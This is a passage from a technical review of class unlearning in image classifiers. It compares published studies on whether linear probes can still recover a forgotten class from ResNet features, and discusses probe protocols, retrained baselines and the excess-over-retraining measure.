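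These percentages are less striking given that the last two blocks and the head contain about 94% of ResNet-18's weights. Energy spread evenly over all the weights would give them a similar share to the 92% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the late layers had less than their proportional share. SalUn's mask did not favour the late blocks either. On CIFAR-10 it selected about two-thirds of the weights in each of the first two blocks and slightly under half in the last. A simpler explanation for why the masks work alike is that most of the weights are in the late layers, so any mask covering half the network falls mostly there.

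The researchers also compared pairs of masks by dividing the number of weights that both masks include by the number that at least one includes. Two random masks of this size would score 0.333.

| Mask compared with SalUn's mask for the forget class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn's mask for another class | 0.397 | 0.405 |
| Mask computed from the retained data | 0.395 | 0.400 |
| Mask computed from the same images with random labels | 0.674 | 0.727 |
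| Fisher mask for the same class | 0.832 | 0.937 |

SalUn's masks for two different classes overlap only slightly more than chance would produce. Their score of 0.397 means that they have about 57% of their weights in common, compared with 50% by chance. This is weak support for Habbati and colleagues' conclusion that SalUn selects largely the same weights whichever class it is meant to remove. The ablation shows that the choice of weights made little difference to how much of the class survived. The Fisher mask gave the same results as SalUn's because the two select nearly the same weights, as their high overlap score shows.

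### Freezing the last block and the head

If unlearning depends on the late layers, it should fail when they cannot change. Habbati and colleagues tested this by freezing the last block and the head and training only the earlier layers, which hold 24.8% of the weights. They kept the loss function and training schedule the same.

Unlearning still worked by the usual measures. Forget accuracy fell to between 0% and 4% in all 60 runs across the two datasets, and retain accuracy matched that of the retrained models. On CIFAR-100, the runs typically needed two or three epochs to reach these accuracies, compared with one for the gradient-based masks. The table compares the features after unlearning. All figures are percentages.

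| Model | Probe accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Probe accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Prototype recovery, CIFAR-10 | Prototype recovery, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned, early layers only | 96.8 | 92.2 | 92.1 | 59.0 |
| Unlearned, SalUn's mask | 98.0 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Retrained | 91.8 | 87.4 | 41.5 | 25.5 |

This result shows that a model can forget a class at its outputs without updates to its late layers or its head's weights. With the head fixed, the model can stop predicting a class only if the features move to where another class has a higher score. The features did move, but a probe still identified the class about as well as it did after SalUn.

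A narrower part of the gradient explanation still holds, in that the choice of layers to update affects how the features are arranged. On CIFAR-100, prototype recovery was 67.9% in the original models and 59.0% after training only the early layers, but about 25% to 27% with the other masks or no mask, close to the level after retraining. Updates that reached the late layers thus made the features resemble a retrained model's by this measure, but probe accuracy stayed about 5 points above retraining. Habbati and colleagues conclude that removing the class would require a different objective, and that applying the same objective to other weights will not remove it. The derivation supports this conclusion, because the error p − q depends only on the outputs, whichever weights are free to change.

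On CIFAR-10, training only the early layers left probe accuracy 1.2 points lower than using SalUn's mask did. That difference is within the 5-point margin, but it is about a fifth of the 6.2 points by which SalUn exceeded retraining, so where the update is applied may also have a small effect on separability. Tripling the learning rate lowered probe accuracy only slightly further, to 96.4%. On CIFAR-100, it also reduced retain accuracy by 3 to 6 points.

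These experiments cover one architecture, one kind of unlearning loss and images of 32 by 32 pixels, and they remove one class at a time. The original models trained for 182 epochs and the retrained ones for only 40, so part of the difference between their features may come from the length of training. This does not affect the comparisons between masks, because those all started from the same original models.

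Gao and colleagues repeated their probe tests on another architecture, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. After they used random labelling to unlearn three CIFAR-10 classes, probe accuracy on those classes was 98.26%, compared with 98.22% for the original model. But this network had already been trained on ImageNet, and a version fine-tuned without the three classes also reached 97.35%, so most of the class information in the network's features did not come from the forgotten CIFAR-10 images.

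## Testing for the class with a linear probe

Probe accuracy depends on the network's features, but also on how researchers build and train the probe. The basic procedure is the same throughout this literature:

1. Freeze the encoder, so that training the probe cannot change the features.
2. Choose a layer and turn its output into one vector per image.
3. Choose the labels, which can name every class or only separate the forget class from the rest.
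4. Train a linear classifier on the vectors and labels of a set of images that includes the forget class.
5. Measure its accuracy on held-out images, separately for the forget class and the retained classes.

The last step needs accuracy on both the forget class and the retained classes, because a probe that assigned every image to the forget class would score 100% on that class. Real probes can also gain accuracy on the forget class by mislabelling some images from the retained classes. When Gao and colleagues retrained networks without one CIFAR-10 class, the networks' own heads correctly labelled 94.74% of the retained classes' test images, but the ten-class probes correctly labelled only 90.49%. In the study by Yong and colleagues, the probe on the retrained network lost only half a percentage point of accuracy on the retained classes, but it also recognised far fewer images of the forget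 class. Part of the 32-point difference between the two studies' baselines may come from the position of each probe's boundary between the forget class and neighbouring classes.

Held-out images are especially important here because the unlearned model's encoder once trained on the forget images and may have fitted them closely, while the retrained encoder never saw them. On training images, the gap between the two models would therefore reflect both knowledge of the class and memory of individual photographs. Yong and colleagues report accuracy on the "forget set", their name for the training data to be removed. Their original model labels 98.65% of it correctly, well above the 93.98% that Gao and colleagues' original models reached on test images. If the probe results also come from training images, memorised photographs may account for some of the 25-point gap between selective synaptic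 dampening (SSD) and retraining.

### All classes or one against the rest

Gao and colleagues and Yong and colleagues trained their probes to distinguish all the classes. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, trained theirs only to separate the forget class from the rest. They studied vertical federated learning, in which several organisations hold different parts of each record. Each organisation runs its own encoder and sends the resulting features to another party, which holds the labels and the head. That party could therefore probe the features directly.

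Their probe was 82.8% accurate on a retrained CIFAR-10 model. If the test data had the dataset's natural proportions, always choosing "not the forget class" would be 90% accurate, so the two groups must have had roughly equal weight. Random guessing would then be 50% accurate, whereas with a ten-class probe it would label about 10% of the forget class correctly. We therefore cannot compare the 82.8% with the 77.35% for Gao and colleagues' retrained models.

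The choice of labels can even decide whether a probe succeeds at all. Suppose the features are a single number h, with two retained classes at −1 and 1 and the forget class between them at 0. A three-class linear probe can give the classes these scores:

−2h − 1, 0 and 2h − 1

The forget class has the middle score, which is the highest at h = 0, and each retained class has the highest score at its own position, so this probe makes no errors. But a two-way logistic probe gives the forget class a probability that only rises or only falls with h. If the forget class and the rest have equal weight, and the two retained classes are equally common, the best slope is zero by symmetry and the probe does no better than chance. A separating boundary is more likely to exist in features with 512 dimensions, but a class that lies among the others is still harder for a two-way probe to separate.

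### Amount of data, class balance and regularisation

A probe trained on few labelled images does best when the images of a class cluster tightly. Jeon and colleagues replaced each model's head with a randomly initialised one, froze the encoder and trained the new head on a random 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set (1,000 images, or about 100 per class). After unlearning by Bad Teacher, SalUn or random labelling, the new heads correctly labelled more than 82% of the forget class's test images, compared with at most 41% on the retrained encoder.

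That gap is over 41 points, compared with 15 points between random labelling and retraining in Gao and colleagues' experiment with the full dataset. The two teams trained different networks, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to the amount of data. But Habbati and colleagues, whose results are described in the previous section, found a similar contrast within one study. On CIFAR-10, SalUn scored 6.2 points above retraining when tested with a linear probe, but 51.7 points above it when the test used the average of only five images. Locating a class takes only a few examples if it forms a tight cluster, but many if it is scattered. Tests with little data therefore show how easily someone could recover the class, while tests with plentiful data show whether they could recover it at all.

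A small training set also makes it easier for the probe to fit accidental patterns. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that, for N points in general position in d dimensions, the share of all two-way labellings that a linear classifier can fit perfectly is

P(at most d heads in N − 1 fair coin tosses)

A linear classifier with 512 features can perfectly fit about 79% of random labellings of 1,000 images, so a perfect fit to the training set would be poor evidence that the features encode the class. With 50,000 images, the share is practically zero.

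Class balance affects the score by moving the probe's boundary. A two-way probe trained on CIFAR-100 in its natural proportions gets 99 retained images for every forget image, so it can reach 99% overall accuracy without recognising a single forget image. Giving the forget images more weight raises accuracy on that class and usually lowers it on the others, even though the features are the same. Training the probe to distinguish all classes of a balanced dataset avoids this problem, since each class has the same number of images.

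Regularisation penalises large weights in the probe, which reduces overfitting when data are scarce. It can also hide a class that remains perfectly separable. Suppose the forget class differs from the others along one direction, and unlearning shrinks the features by a factor of ten along it. A probe with no penalty can compensate by making its weight in that direction ten times larger, so the best possible accuracy does not change. But the usual penalty grows with the square of the weight, so keeping the same boundary makes the penalty on that weight 100 times larger. Plain gradient descent also changes the score 100 times more slowly along that direction, because the factor of ten enters once through the gradient and again through the feature. Researchers can reduce these problems by rescaling the features, tuning the penalty on separate validation images and training until the loss stops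 falling.

The published protocols train the probe differently. Yu and colleagues used logistic regression with a squared-weight penalty and up to 1,000 iterations. Yong and colleagues trained for ten epochs with stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001. Gao and colleagues do not state their probe's optimiser or penalty, so it is hard to tell why their baseline is so much higher.

### Layer depth, pooling and nonlinear probes

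Most studies probe the input to the head, but earlier layers can also contain class information. Yu and colleagues probed ResNet-18 at three depths after Boundary Unlearning, which moves the decision boundary so that forget images fall into other classes. The table gives two-way probe accuracy in per cent. The COVID-19 dataset consists of chest X-rays.

| Layer | CIFAR-10: retrained | CIFAR-10: unlearned | CIFAR-100: retrained | CIFAR-100: unlearned | COVID-19: retrained | COVID-19: unlearned |
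|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After first block | 67.6 | 67.1 | 68.7 | 69.3 | 71.4 | 76.7 |
| After second block | 76.2 | 80.7 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 89.9 |
| Input to the head | 83.3 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 79.4 | 79.5 | 95.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the unlearned model already scores higher than the retrained model at the second block. On CIFAR-100, it scores higher only at the input to the head, partly because the retrained model's score falls there. The X-ray results support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the residue extends through the network's depth, since the unlearned model scores 5.3 points higher even after the first block. The CIFAR-100 results do not support that conclusion for the middle layer.

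Probing an early convolutional layer also requires deciding whether to pool its output. In the usual CIFAR version of ResNet-18, the first block produces 64 channels of 32 by 32 values, or 65,536 numbers per image. Averaging each channel reduces this to 64 numbers but discards where in the image each feature occurred. A linear probe on all 65,536 numbers can reproduce any linear probe on the averages, so its best possible score is at least as high. But its input has more dimensions than CIFAR-10 has training images, so by Cover's formula it can fit any two-way labelling of them, and it can easily overfit and score lower in practice.

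Nonlinear probes involve a similar trade-off, and switching to one can raise or lower the excess over retraining. Yu and colleagues repeated their tests with a small neural network that had one hidden layer of 128 units. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 86.7% for the retrained model but fell from 88.1% to 87.1% after Boundary Unlearning, so the excess shrank from 4.8 points to 0.4. It also shrank on the X-rays, from 16.6 points to 11.8, but grew on CIFAR-100, from 5.1 to 7.2.

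To build a stronger nonlinear probe, Jeon and colleagues froze the network's layers up to a chosen depth, reinitialised the later encoder layers and trained these with a new head to separate forget images from retained ones. On the original model, this probe easily fitted the training images. On the retrained model, it could not fit all of them from either of the last two layers tested, and its accuracy was lower at the last layer. The accuracy gap between the models was still small, which is one reason Jeon and colleagues preferred to estimate mutual information.

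### Results for unlearned models

The next table shows Gao and colleagues' results for removing one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18 and 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes from a ResNet-50. All figures are percentages of the forgotten classes' test images. "Output" is the model's own accuracy.

| Model | CIFAR-10, one class: output | CIFAR-10, one class: probe | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes: output | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes: probe |
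|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 94.02 | 66.02 | 66.08 |
| Retrained | 0.00 | 77.35 | 0.00 | 30.36 |
| Random labelling | 0.00 | 92.49 | 0.98 | 57.82 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 92.57 | 3.40 | 56.52 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00 | 67.09 | 0.00 | 54.68 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 74.79 | 5.48 | 56.90 |
| UNSIR | 0.48 | 85.29 | 9.72 | 61.10 |

The results are clearer on Tiny-ImageNet, where probe accuracy after every method was 24 to 31 points above the retrained model's and within about 12 points of the original model's. On CIFAR-10, random labelling and SalUn left the class almost as readable as before, but NegGrad+ and SCRUB scored below the retrained model. SCRUB was only 2.6 points below, and its probe accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.0 points across the ten choices of forget class. NegGrad+ was 10.3 points below, with a standard deviation of 4.9. We therefore cannot say that every method leaves excess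 class information on every dataset.

Yong and colleagues tested a partly different set of methods on CIFAR-10. In their experiments, Amnesiac fine-tunes the original model for five epochs. Boundary Shrink is a version of Boundary Unlearning. POUR-P and POUR-D are two versions of a method designed to change the features.

| Model | Forget class: output | Forget class: probe | Retained classes: output | Retained classes: probe |
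|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65 | 98.20 | 98.35 | 98.11 |
| Retrained | 0.00 | 45.14 | 98.74 | 98.26 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 46.02 | 98.98 | 98.08 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.55 | 49.38 | 84.27 | 85.19 |
| UNSIR | 0.00 | 54.18 | 27.55 | 23.91 |
| Amnesiac | 0.00 | 74.68 | 97.87 | 97.45 |
| SSD | 0.00 | 70.24 | 97.39 | 97.37 |
| POUR-P | 0.00 | 83.38 | 98.36 | 98.10 |
| POUR-D | 0.02 | 70.24 | 96.90 | 96.50 |

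Amnesiac and SSD would both pass the standard checks, yet their probe accuracies are 25 to 30 points above retraining. SCRUB is within a point of retraining, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, where it was also close to the baseline. But on Tiny-ImageNet it was 26.5 points above retraining, so its success on the smaller dataset does not carry over.

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) finds that the remaining linear separability also depends on which class is forgotten. It reports probe accuracy for each class, using a separate unlearned model each time. In Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, probe accuracy for retrained models ranged from 71.4% for cats to 87.4% for trucks. Models produced by Boundary Unlearning scored higher than retrained models for all ten classes, with gaps ranging from 2.3 points for frogs to 9.1 for birds. A result for one class may therefore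 not generalize well to the others.

### Does the probe find the class or learn it?

A probe trains on labelled examples of the forget class, so it might learn to recognise the class even if the encoder contained nothing specific to that class. Researchers who study what networks represent faced this problem well before it arose in unlearning.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of a network without changing the network. They found that the classes were easier to separate linearly in deeper layers. A linear probe measures how far the encoder has arranged information about the label into a form that a linear classifier can use. Later layers cannot hold more of that information, in Shannon's sense, than the pixels do, because each layer computes its output from the one before.

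Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a high score comes from the probe itself. They studied probes that predict parts of speech from a language model's features. For comparison, they invented a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the probe had to predict wherever the word appeared. The features had no reason to encode these tags, so a probe could do well only by memorising which tag belonged to which word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as

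selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Linear probes and probes with a hidden layer had similar accuracy on parts of speech, but those with a hidden layer were much better at the control task and therefore less selective. A high score from a flexible probe is weaker evidence about the features, because the probe could have learned much of the task itself.

This control does not transfer directly to photographs. Words from the training sentences recur in the test sentences, so a probe can reuse the tags it memorised. Test photographs do not appear in the training set, so any probe trained on random labels would score at chance on them. Yu and colleagues ran a similar test, unlearning a random 5% or 10% of the images instead of a class. Probes trained to separate the deleted images from the retained ones scored between 44.6% and 54.2%, and retrained models gave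 scores in the same range. This shows that probes do not succeed on arbitrary groups of images, but it leaves open whether they can learn a new visual category.

The retrained model provides a better control because its encoder never trained on the class, which is still a real one. The images, labels and probe stay the same, and only the encoder's training data change. Retrained models score well above chance in both tables, so a probe can learn to recognize many of the class's images from features that developed without them. The excess over retraining serves a similar purpose to selectivity, except that the comparison changes the network instead of the labels.

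A high score therefore shows that someone who has the encoder and enough labelled images can build a working classifier for the class. It does not show that all of this ability came from the forget data, or that an attacker gains much in practice. Someone with 5,000 labelled photographs of airplanes could train an airplane classifier without the unlearned model. Jeon and colleagues' result is more worrying in this respect, because about 100 images per class were enough. Because the linear probe depends on real labelled data, *Source-Free Class Relearning* treats it as a diagnostic, separate from the paper's own attack, which uses synthetic data.

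### Why a low score does not show absence

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that makes the limits of a probe explicit. Let V be the set of predictors that someone is able to use, such as all linear probes. The usable information, or V-information, that features h provide about a label y is

I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | h)

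H_V(y) is the lowest average log loss that a predictor in V can achieve without the features, and H_V(y | h) is the lowest it can achieve with them. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference between them is Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller V, the same features can provide less usable information, or none.

The earlier example with classes at −1, 0 and 1 shows how large the difference can be. With equal weight on the forget class and the rest, a two-way predictor without the features has a loss of 1 bit. The best linear logistic probe has the same loss, so the features provide zero usable information for linear probes. Yet h determines the label exactly, so the Shannon information between them is 1 bit. Replacing h with its absolute value puts the forget class at 0 and both retained classes at 1, which lets a linear probe separate them perfectly. This adds no information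 about the class but makes the existing information usable. A neural network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value, so a nonlinear probe could detect the forget class from h directly.

A more flexible probe can also fail because of its training. In Yu and colleagues' tests on ModelNet, a collection of 3D object models, the network with a hidden layer of 128 units scored 65.1% on the retrained encoder, compared with 71.6% for the linear probe. The larger probe can reproduce any linear rule, so its lower score must come from how it was fitted to the available data, not from less information in the features. A low score from a single probe with untuned settings is therefore weak evidence that a class is gone.

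Sometimes the score falls because unlearning has damaged the whole encoder. In Yong and colleagues' experiment, UNSIR's probe accuracy of 54.18% on the forget class looks fairly close to retraining, but the same probe was only 23.91% accurate on the retained classes. When Yu and colleagues ran Boundary Unlearning on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs instead of one, the excess over retraining shrank from 4.4 points to 0.6, but the model's retain accuracy fell from 79.2% to 21.8%. On the X-rays, the excess was 15.9 points after both one and 20 epochs, even though retain accuracy fell from 89.3% to 68.2%.

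## Why a network that never saw the class can also be probed for it

Features learned for some classes also describe others, so a probe can recognise a class that the encoder never trained on. This feature transfer also lets engineers reuse a network trained on one set of images for another task. Gao and colleagues consider it the main reason that probes on their retrained models reach high accuracy.

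### How features transfer to a missing class

Suppose a network learns to distinguish trucks, ships and horses but never sees a car. Its encoder computes two numbers, a and b, where a is 1 if the object has wheels, b is 1 if it has large flat sides, and each is 0 otherwise. Trucks are then at (1, 1), ships at (0, 1) and horses at (0, 0). Cars have wheels but no large flat sides, so they are at (1, 0), where there is no retained class. The difference a − b is 1 for cars and at most 0 for the other classes, so a linear probe can pick out the cars perfectly. The network's own head has no output for cars, so it gives them another label, as the retrained models of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues did when they labelled most automobiles as trucks.

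A second encoder could separate the same three classes with the single number a + b, which is 2 for trucks, 1 for ships and 0 for horses. A car also scores 1, so no probe could tell it from a ship. Both encoders separate the retained classes perfectly without having trained on cars, but a probe can identify cars only from the first encoder's features. The retained data therefore do not fully determine a retrained model's probe accuracy.

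If the explanation is right, removing a class's close relatives along with it should lower probe accuracy on the retrained model. Gao and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 fit this prediction. The dataset's 100 classes form 20 groups of five related classes, such as large carnivores. Probe accuracy on the retrained model was 85.20% when the researchers removed one class and kept its four relatives, but 60.94% when they removed two whole groups. Accuracy on the original models was about 75% in both cases, so the larger set of classes was not harder in general. Part of the drop must have another cause, because the second probe also had to distinguish ten unfamiliar classes from one another.

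Features learned from other classes can transfer well enough for a linear probe to recognise a class the network never saw, even if that class doesn't form a compact cluster. On Gao and colleagues' retrained CIFAR-10 models, the nearest-mean rule recognised 47.06% of the forget class, while the linear probe recognised 77.35%. After random labelling, the nearest-mean rule recognised 80.25% and the probe 92.49%. Jeon and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions and found that retraining scattered the forget class over several clusters. But in Yu and colleagues' similar plot for chest X-rays, the missing class formed a clear cluster of its own in the retrained model.

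### Four baselines for one dataset and architecture

Four studies have probed a ResNet-18 retrained without one CIFAR-10 class, using probes that cover all ten classes. Their results range from about 41% to 92%.

| Study | Probe accuracy on the forget class (%) | Training of the retrained model | Training of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | at most 41 | same procedure as the original | 2% of the training images |
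| Yong and colleagues | 45.14 | up to 50 epochs, starting from CIFAR-100 weights | full dataset, ten epochs |
| Gao and colleagues | 77.35 | up to 200 epochs, starting from random weights | full dataset |
| Habbati and colleagues | 91.8 | 40 epochs, starting from random weights | logistic regression |

Jeon and colleagues' low figure probably reflects their small training set, since a probe needs many examples to locate a scattered class.

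Yong and colleagues used the full dataset but trained the probe only briefly. A probe can quickly learn the retained classes, which form well-separated clusters, but it takes longer to learn a class that lies among them. The network's earlier training on CIFAR-100 cannot easily explain the low score, because training on more kinds of object should help features transfer.

The position of the probe's boundary also affects its accuracy on the forget class. Retraining lowered the probe's average accuracy over all ten classes by similar amounts in the two studies, by 4.8 points for Gao and colleagues (94.0% to 89.2%) and 5.2 points for Yong and colleagues (98.1% to 92.9%). The additional errors fell on both the retained classes and the forget class in Gao and colleagues' study, but almost entirely on the forget class in Yong and colleagues'. Comparing only forget-class accuracy therefore exaggerates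 the difference between the two encoders. The comparison between studies is rough, since Yong and colleagues may have measured accuracy on training images.

The 91.8% that Habbati and colleagues report is harder to explain. Their stronger image augmentation, which included randomly erasing parts of each picture, may have produced more transferable features. Their CIFAR-100 results also suggest that the ten classes they tested may have been unusually easy, or that the probe may have had an easier task than in Gao and colleagues' study. When unlearning could change only the early layers, the probe recognised 92.2% of the forget class, while the models correctly labelled about 72% to 74% of images from retained classes. A probe choosing among 100 classes on new images would not normally do so well.

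These differences in protocol are large enough to hide the effect of unlearning. A score of 75% would be 30 points above Yong and colleagues' baseline but 17 points below Habbati and colleagues'.

### Measuring the excess

Yu and colleagues argue that absolute probe accuracy is uninformative for this reason and compare each unlearned model with a retrained one. They call the difference the forgetting gap. With A for probe accuracy under a fixed protocol, it is the same quantity as the excess over retraining:

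excess over retraining = A(unlearned) − A(retrained)

Their results show that a probe's absolute accuracy can be misleading. After Amnesiac unlearning, a probe separated the forget class from the rest with 86.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and only 61.4% on Yahoo Answers, a collection of text questions. But probes on the retrained models, which never saw the class, scored 82.8% and 53.7%. The excess over retraining was therefore larger on Yahoo Answers (7.7 points) than on CIFAR-10 (3.9 points), even though the probe was less accurate on Yahoo Answers.

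It can also help to express the excess as a share of what the original model had:

share remaining = [A(unlearned) − A(retrained)] / [A(original) − A(retrained)]

For one class of CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues measured probe accuracies of 94.02% for the original model, 92.49% after random labelling and 77.35% after retraining. The original model was therefore 16.67 points above the retrained one. Random labelling left 15.14 of those points, or about 91%, and UNSIR left about 48%.

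The next table applies the first formula to all six of Gao and colleagues' settings. The first row gives the retrained model's probe accuracy in per cent, and the other rows give the excess in percentage points.

| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-10, 3 classes | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 1 class | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained (accuracy) | 77.4 | 67.3 | 85.2 | 60.9 | 46.4 | 30.4 |
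| Original | +16.7 | +26.7 | −10.2 | +15.0 | +14.4 | +35.7 |
| Random labelling | +15.1 | +22.9 | −6.2 | +11.1 | +11.6 | +27.5 |
| SalUn | +15.2 | +22.3 | −7.4 | +11.7 | +9.2 | +26.2 |
| NegGrad+ | −10.3 | +6.6 | −18.0 | +1.4 | +11.6 | +24.3 |
| SCRUB | −2.6 | +10.9 | −12.8 | +6.0 | +9.6 | +26.5 |
| UNSIR | +7.9 | +3.3 | −11.6 | +6.7 | +14.8 | +30.7 |

When Gao and colleagues removed several classes, every method in the table left a positive excess on every dataset. The results were less consistent when they removed only one class.

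#### When the excess is negative

A negative excess on the forget class alone is weak evidence of unusually thorough forgetting. On one class of CIFAR-10, NegGrad+ scores 10.3 points below retraining, but the probe results also differ on the retained classes. On the retrained encoder, the probe recognised about 770 of the 1,000 forget-class images, but its accuracy on the retained classes was 4.25 points lower than that of the network's own head, or about 380 more errors among 9,000 test images. After NegGrad+, the probe recognised about 670 forget-class images and made only about 60 more errors on the retained classes than the network's head did. Over all ten classes, probe accuracy was 89.6% after NegGrad+ and 89.2% after retraining. The forget class is therefore not clearly harder to separate after NegGrad+.

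For one CIFAR-100 class, probe accuracy is higher on the retrained model (85.2%) than on the original (75.0%). The original therefore has no excess over the retrained model, and the share remaining is meaningless. It would be 61% for random labelling and 176% for NegGrad+, even though NegGrad+ had the lowest probe accuracy in the table's column.

One possible cause is that the original encoder overfit. It trained on the forget images, so it may cluster their features more tightly than those of new images from the same class. A probe fitted to those clusters can draw its boundary too close to them and miss test images. The retrained encoder trained on no images of the forget class, so its features for the probe's training and test images are more alike.

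Chance may also contribute, since the average covers only five classes with 100 test images each. Which model scores higher also depends on the classification rule. With the nearest-mean rule, the original model scores higher on one class of CIFAR-100 (75.0% against 70.4%). On one class of Tiny-ImageNet, the original model scores higher with the linear probe (60.8% against 46.4%), but the retrained model scores higher with the nearest-mean rule (71.2% against 60.0%). Single-class averages on these two datasets are therefore a poor basis for ranking methods.

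#### Comparing the excess across studies

Subtracting the baseline does not make all studies comparable. On CIFAR-10, Amnesiac unlearning left probe accuracy 29.5 points above the baseline in Yong and colleagues' experiment but only 3.9 points above it in Yu and colleagues'. Much of this difference comes from the probes' different scales, since random guessing would score about 10% on the first and 50% on the second.

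Comparing the share of the original model's excess that remains after unlearning partly corrects for scale. In Yong and colleagues' experiment, Amnesiac left about 56% of that excess. Yu and colleagues do not list a probe accuracy for the original CIFAR-10 model, but selective synaptic dampening left the features almost unchanged in their experiment, so the 91.3% probe accuracy after dampening can stand in for the original's. On that assumption, Amnesiac left about 46% of the excess in their experiment.

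The correction does not always make studies agree. UNSIR left about 48% in Gao and colleagues' experiment and 17% in Yong and colleagues', and it fell below the retrained baseline in Yu and colleagues'. It also reduced retain accuracy to below 30% in Yong's and Yu's experiments but not in Gao's, so although all three teams used UNSIR, they were in effect testing different outcomes.

Ranking methods within one study is safer than comparing scores between studies. Across studies, it is reasonable to compare whether a method's excess is clearly positive, provided the method also preserved the retained classes. Damage to the encoder can also lower the score, so Yu and colleagues require the difference from retraining to be small in either direction.

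### From class separation to probe accuracy

Yu and colleagues also give a formula that relates probe accuracy to the distance between classes. Suppose the forget class and all the retained classes together form two equally common groups. Each group has a normal distribution with the same spread σ in every direction, and the group means are μ_u and μ_r. The separation is

SNR = |μ_u − μ_r|² / σ²

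and the accuracy of the best linear classifier is at least

Φ(√SNR / 2)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The formula follows from projecting both groups onto the line through their means. The best boundary is halfway between the means, at a distance of |μ_u − μ_r|/2 from each. An image falls on the wrong side if its deviation towards the other group exceeds that distance, which is √SNR/2 standard deviations.

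According to this formula, the same increase in separation raises accuracy less when accuracy is already high. Moving the means from one standard deviation apart to two raises accuracy from 69.1% to 84.1%, but moving them from four to five raises it only from 97.7% to 99.4%. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, nearly all of Yu and colleagues' models scored above 97%, including the retrained one, and the gaps were below 1.5 points. When accuracy is near 100%, a small excess can therefore accompany a substantial change in the features.

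Applying the formula in reverse converts accuracies into distances. On the X-rays, the retrained model's 79.2% accuracy corresponds to means 1.6 standard deviations apart, and the 94.7% after Boundary Unlearning corresponds to 3.2, about twice as far. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding distances are about 1.9 and 2.2.

These distances are only illustrative, because real features do not satisfy the assumptions. Yu and colleagues also measured separation directly, by dividing the squared distance between the two means by the total variance of both groups. Under the formula's assumptions, this score equals SNR/(2d), where d is the number of features. The retrained CIFAR-10 model scored 0.093. If d is 512, as is usual for a ResNet-18, the SNR would be about 95 and a linear probe should make almost no errors, but the measured accuracy was 82.8%. The score and the accuracy agree only if d is about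 19, which suggests that most of the variation lies in far fewer directions than there are features.

The separation score does not rank datasets correctly either. It was 0.453 for the retrained CIFAR-100 model, almost five times the CIFAR-10 figure, yet probe accuracy was lower, at 73.2%. The retained group in CIFAR-100 contains 99 classes, so a single normal distribution describes it badly. The formula explains why wider separation tends to raise probe accuracy, but it cannot replace a trained probe and a retrained baseline.

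### Several retrained networks and an untrained one

As in the example with cars, two networks can learn the retained classes equally well and still represent a missing class differently. Yong and colleagues found evidence of this in real networks when they compared a retrained CIFAR-10 model with ten others trained from different random seeds. The average CKA was 0.926 on images of the retained classes but 0.800 on images of the forget class. Training thus constrains the features of the missing class less, so a single retrained network is an unreliable baseline.

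Averaging probe accuracy over several retrained networks reduces this uncertainty. If the accuracy varies between networks with a standard deviation of s, the average of n networks has a standard error of s/√n. If s were 4 points, the standard error would be 4 points for one network and about 1.3 for ten. With only one retrained network, SCRUB's excess of −2.6 points on CIFAR-10 would then be too small to interpret.

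Published error figures often do not isolate the variation between training runs. Gao and colleagues report a standard deviation of 4.55 points for their retrained CIFAR-10 models, but this is across forget classes, so it mixes differences between classes with differences between training runs. Habbati and colleagues used three seeds, but the CKA between the retrained and original models is identical to three decimal places for all three seeds of a class, so the seeds seem to share one retrained network per class.

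Yu and colleagues averaged three runs and reported some baselines more than once. The figures for the retrained model are 82.8% and 83.3% on CIFAR-10, and 73.2% and 74.3% on CIFAR-100. If these come from separate runs, the averages vary by about a point. They report an excess of 4.0 to 4.8 points for Boundary Unlearning on CIFAR-10, which is well above that variation.

An untrained network is a useful second reference. Its random filters already respond to colour and texture, which can be enough to recognise some images. A blue background, for instance, makes an airplane more likely than a frog. With both references, the score of an unlearned model divides into three parts:

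A(unlearned) = A(untrained) + [A(retrained) − A(untrained)] + [A(unlearned) − A(retrained)]

The first part reflects what a test can extract from random features, the second what training on the retained classes adds, and the third the excess over those two.

Habbati and colleagues measured random features, transfer and excess for prototype recovery, their test with five example images, but did not measure all three for the linear probe. On CIFAR-10, SalUn's score of 93.2% consists of 25.5 points from random features, 16.0 from transfer and 51.7 of excess. On CIFAR-100, its score of 25.5% consists of 22.4 points from random features and 3.1 from transfer, with no excess. The test can detect learned class information on CIFAR-100, since the original models scored 67.9%, but SalUn lowered the score to the level of the retrained models. These SalUn models still had an excess of about 5 points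 on the linear probe.

### Pretrained encoders

Many networks start from weights pretrained on a larger dataset, which may have included the forget class. Retraining then usually means fine-tuning the original pretrained weights again on only the retained data. This removes the influence of the forget images in the fine-tuning data but keeps anything the encoder learned about the class during pretraining.

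Gao and colleagues' results show how much this changes the baseline. They trained ResNets from random weights and fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives probe accuracy on the forgotten classes as a percentage.

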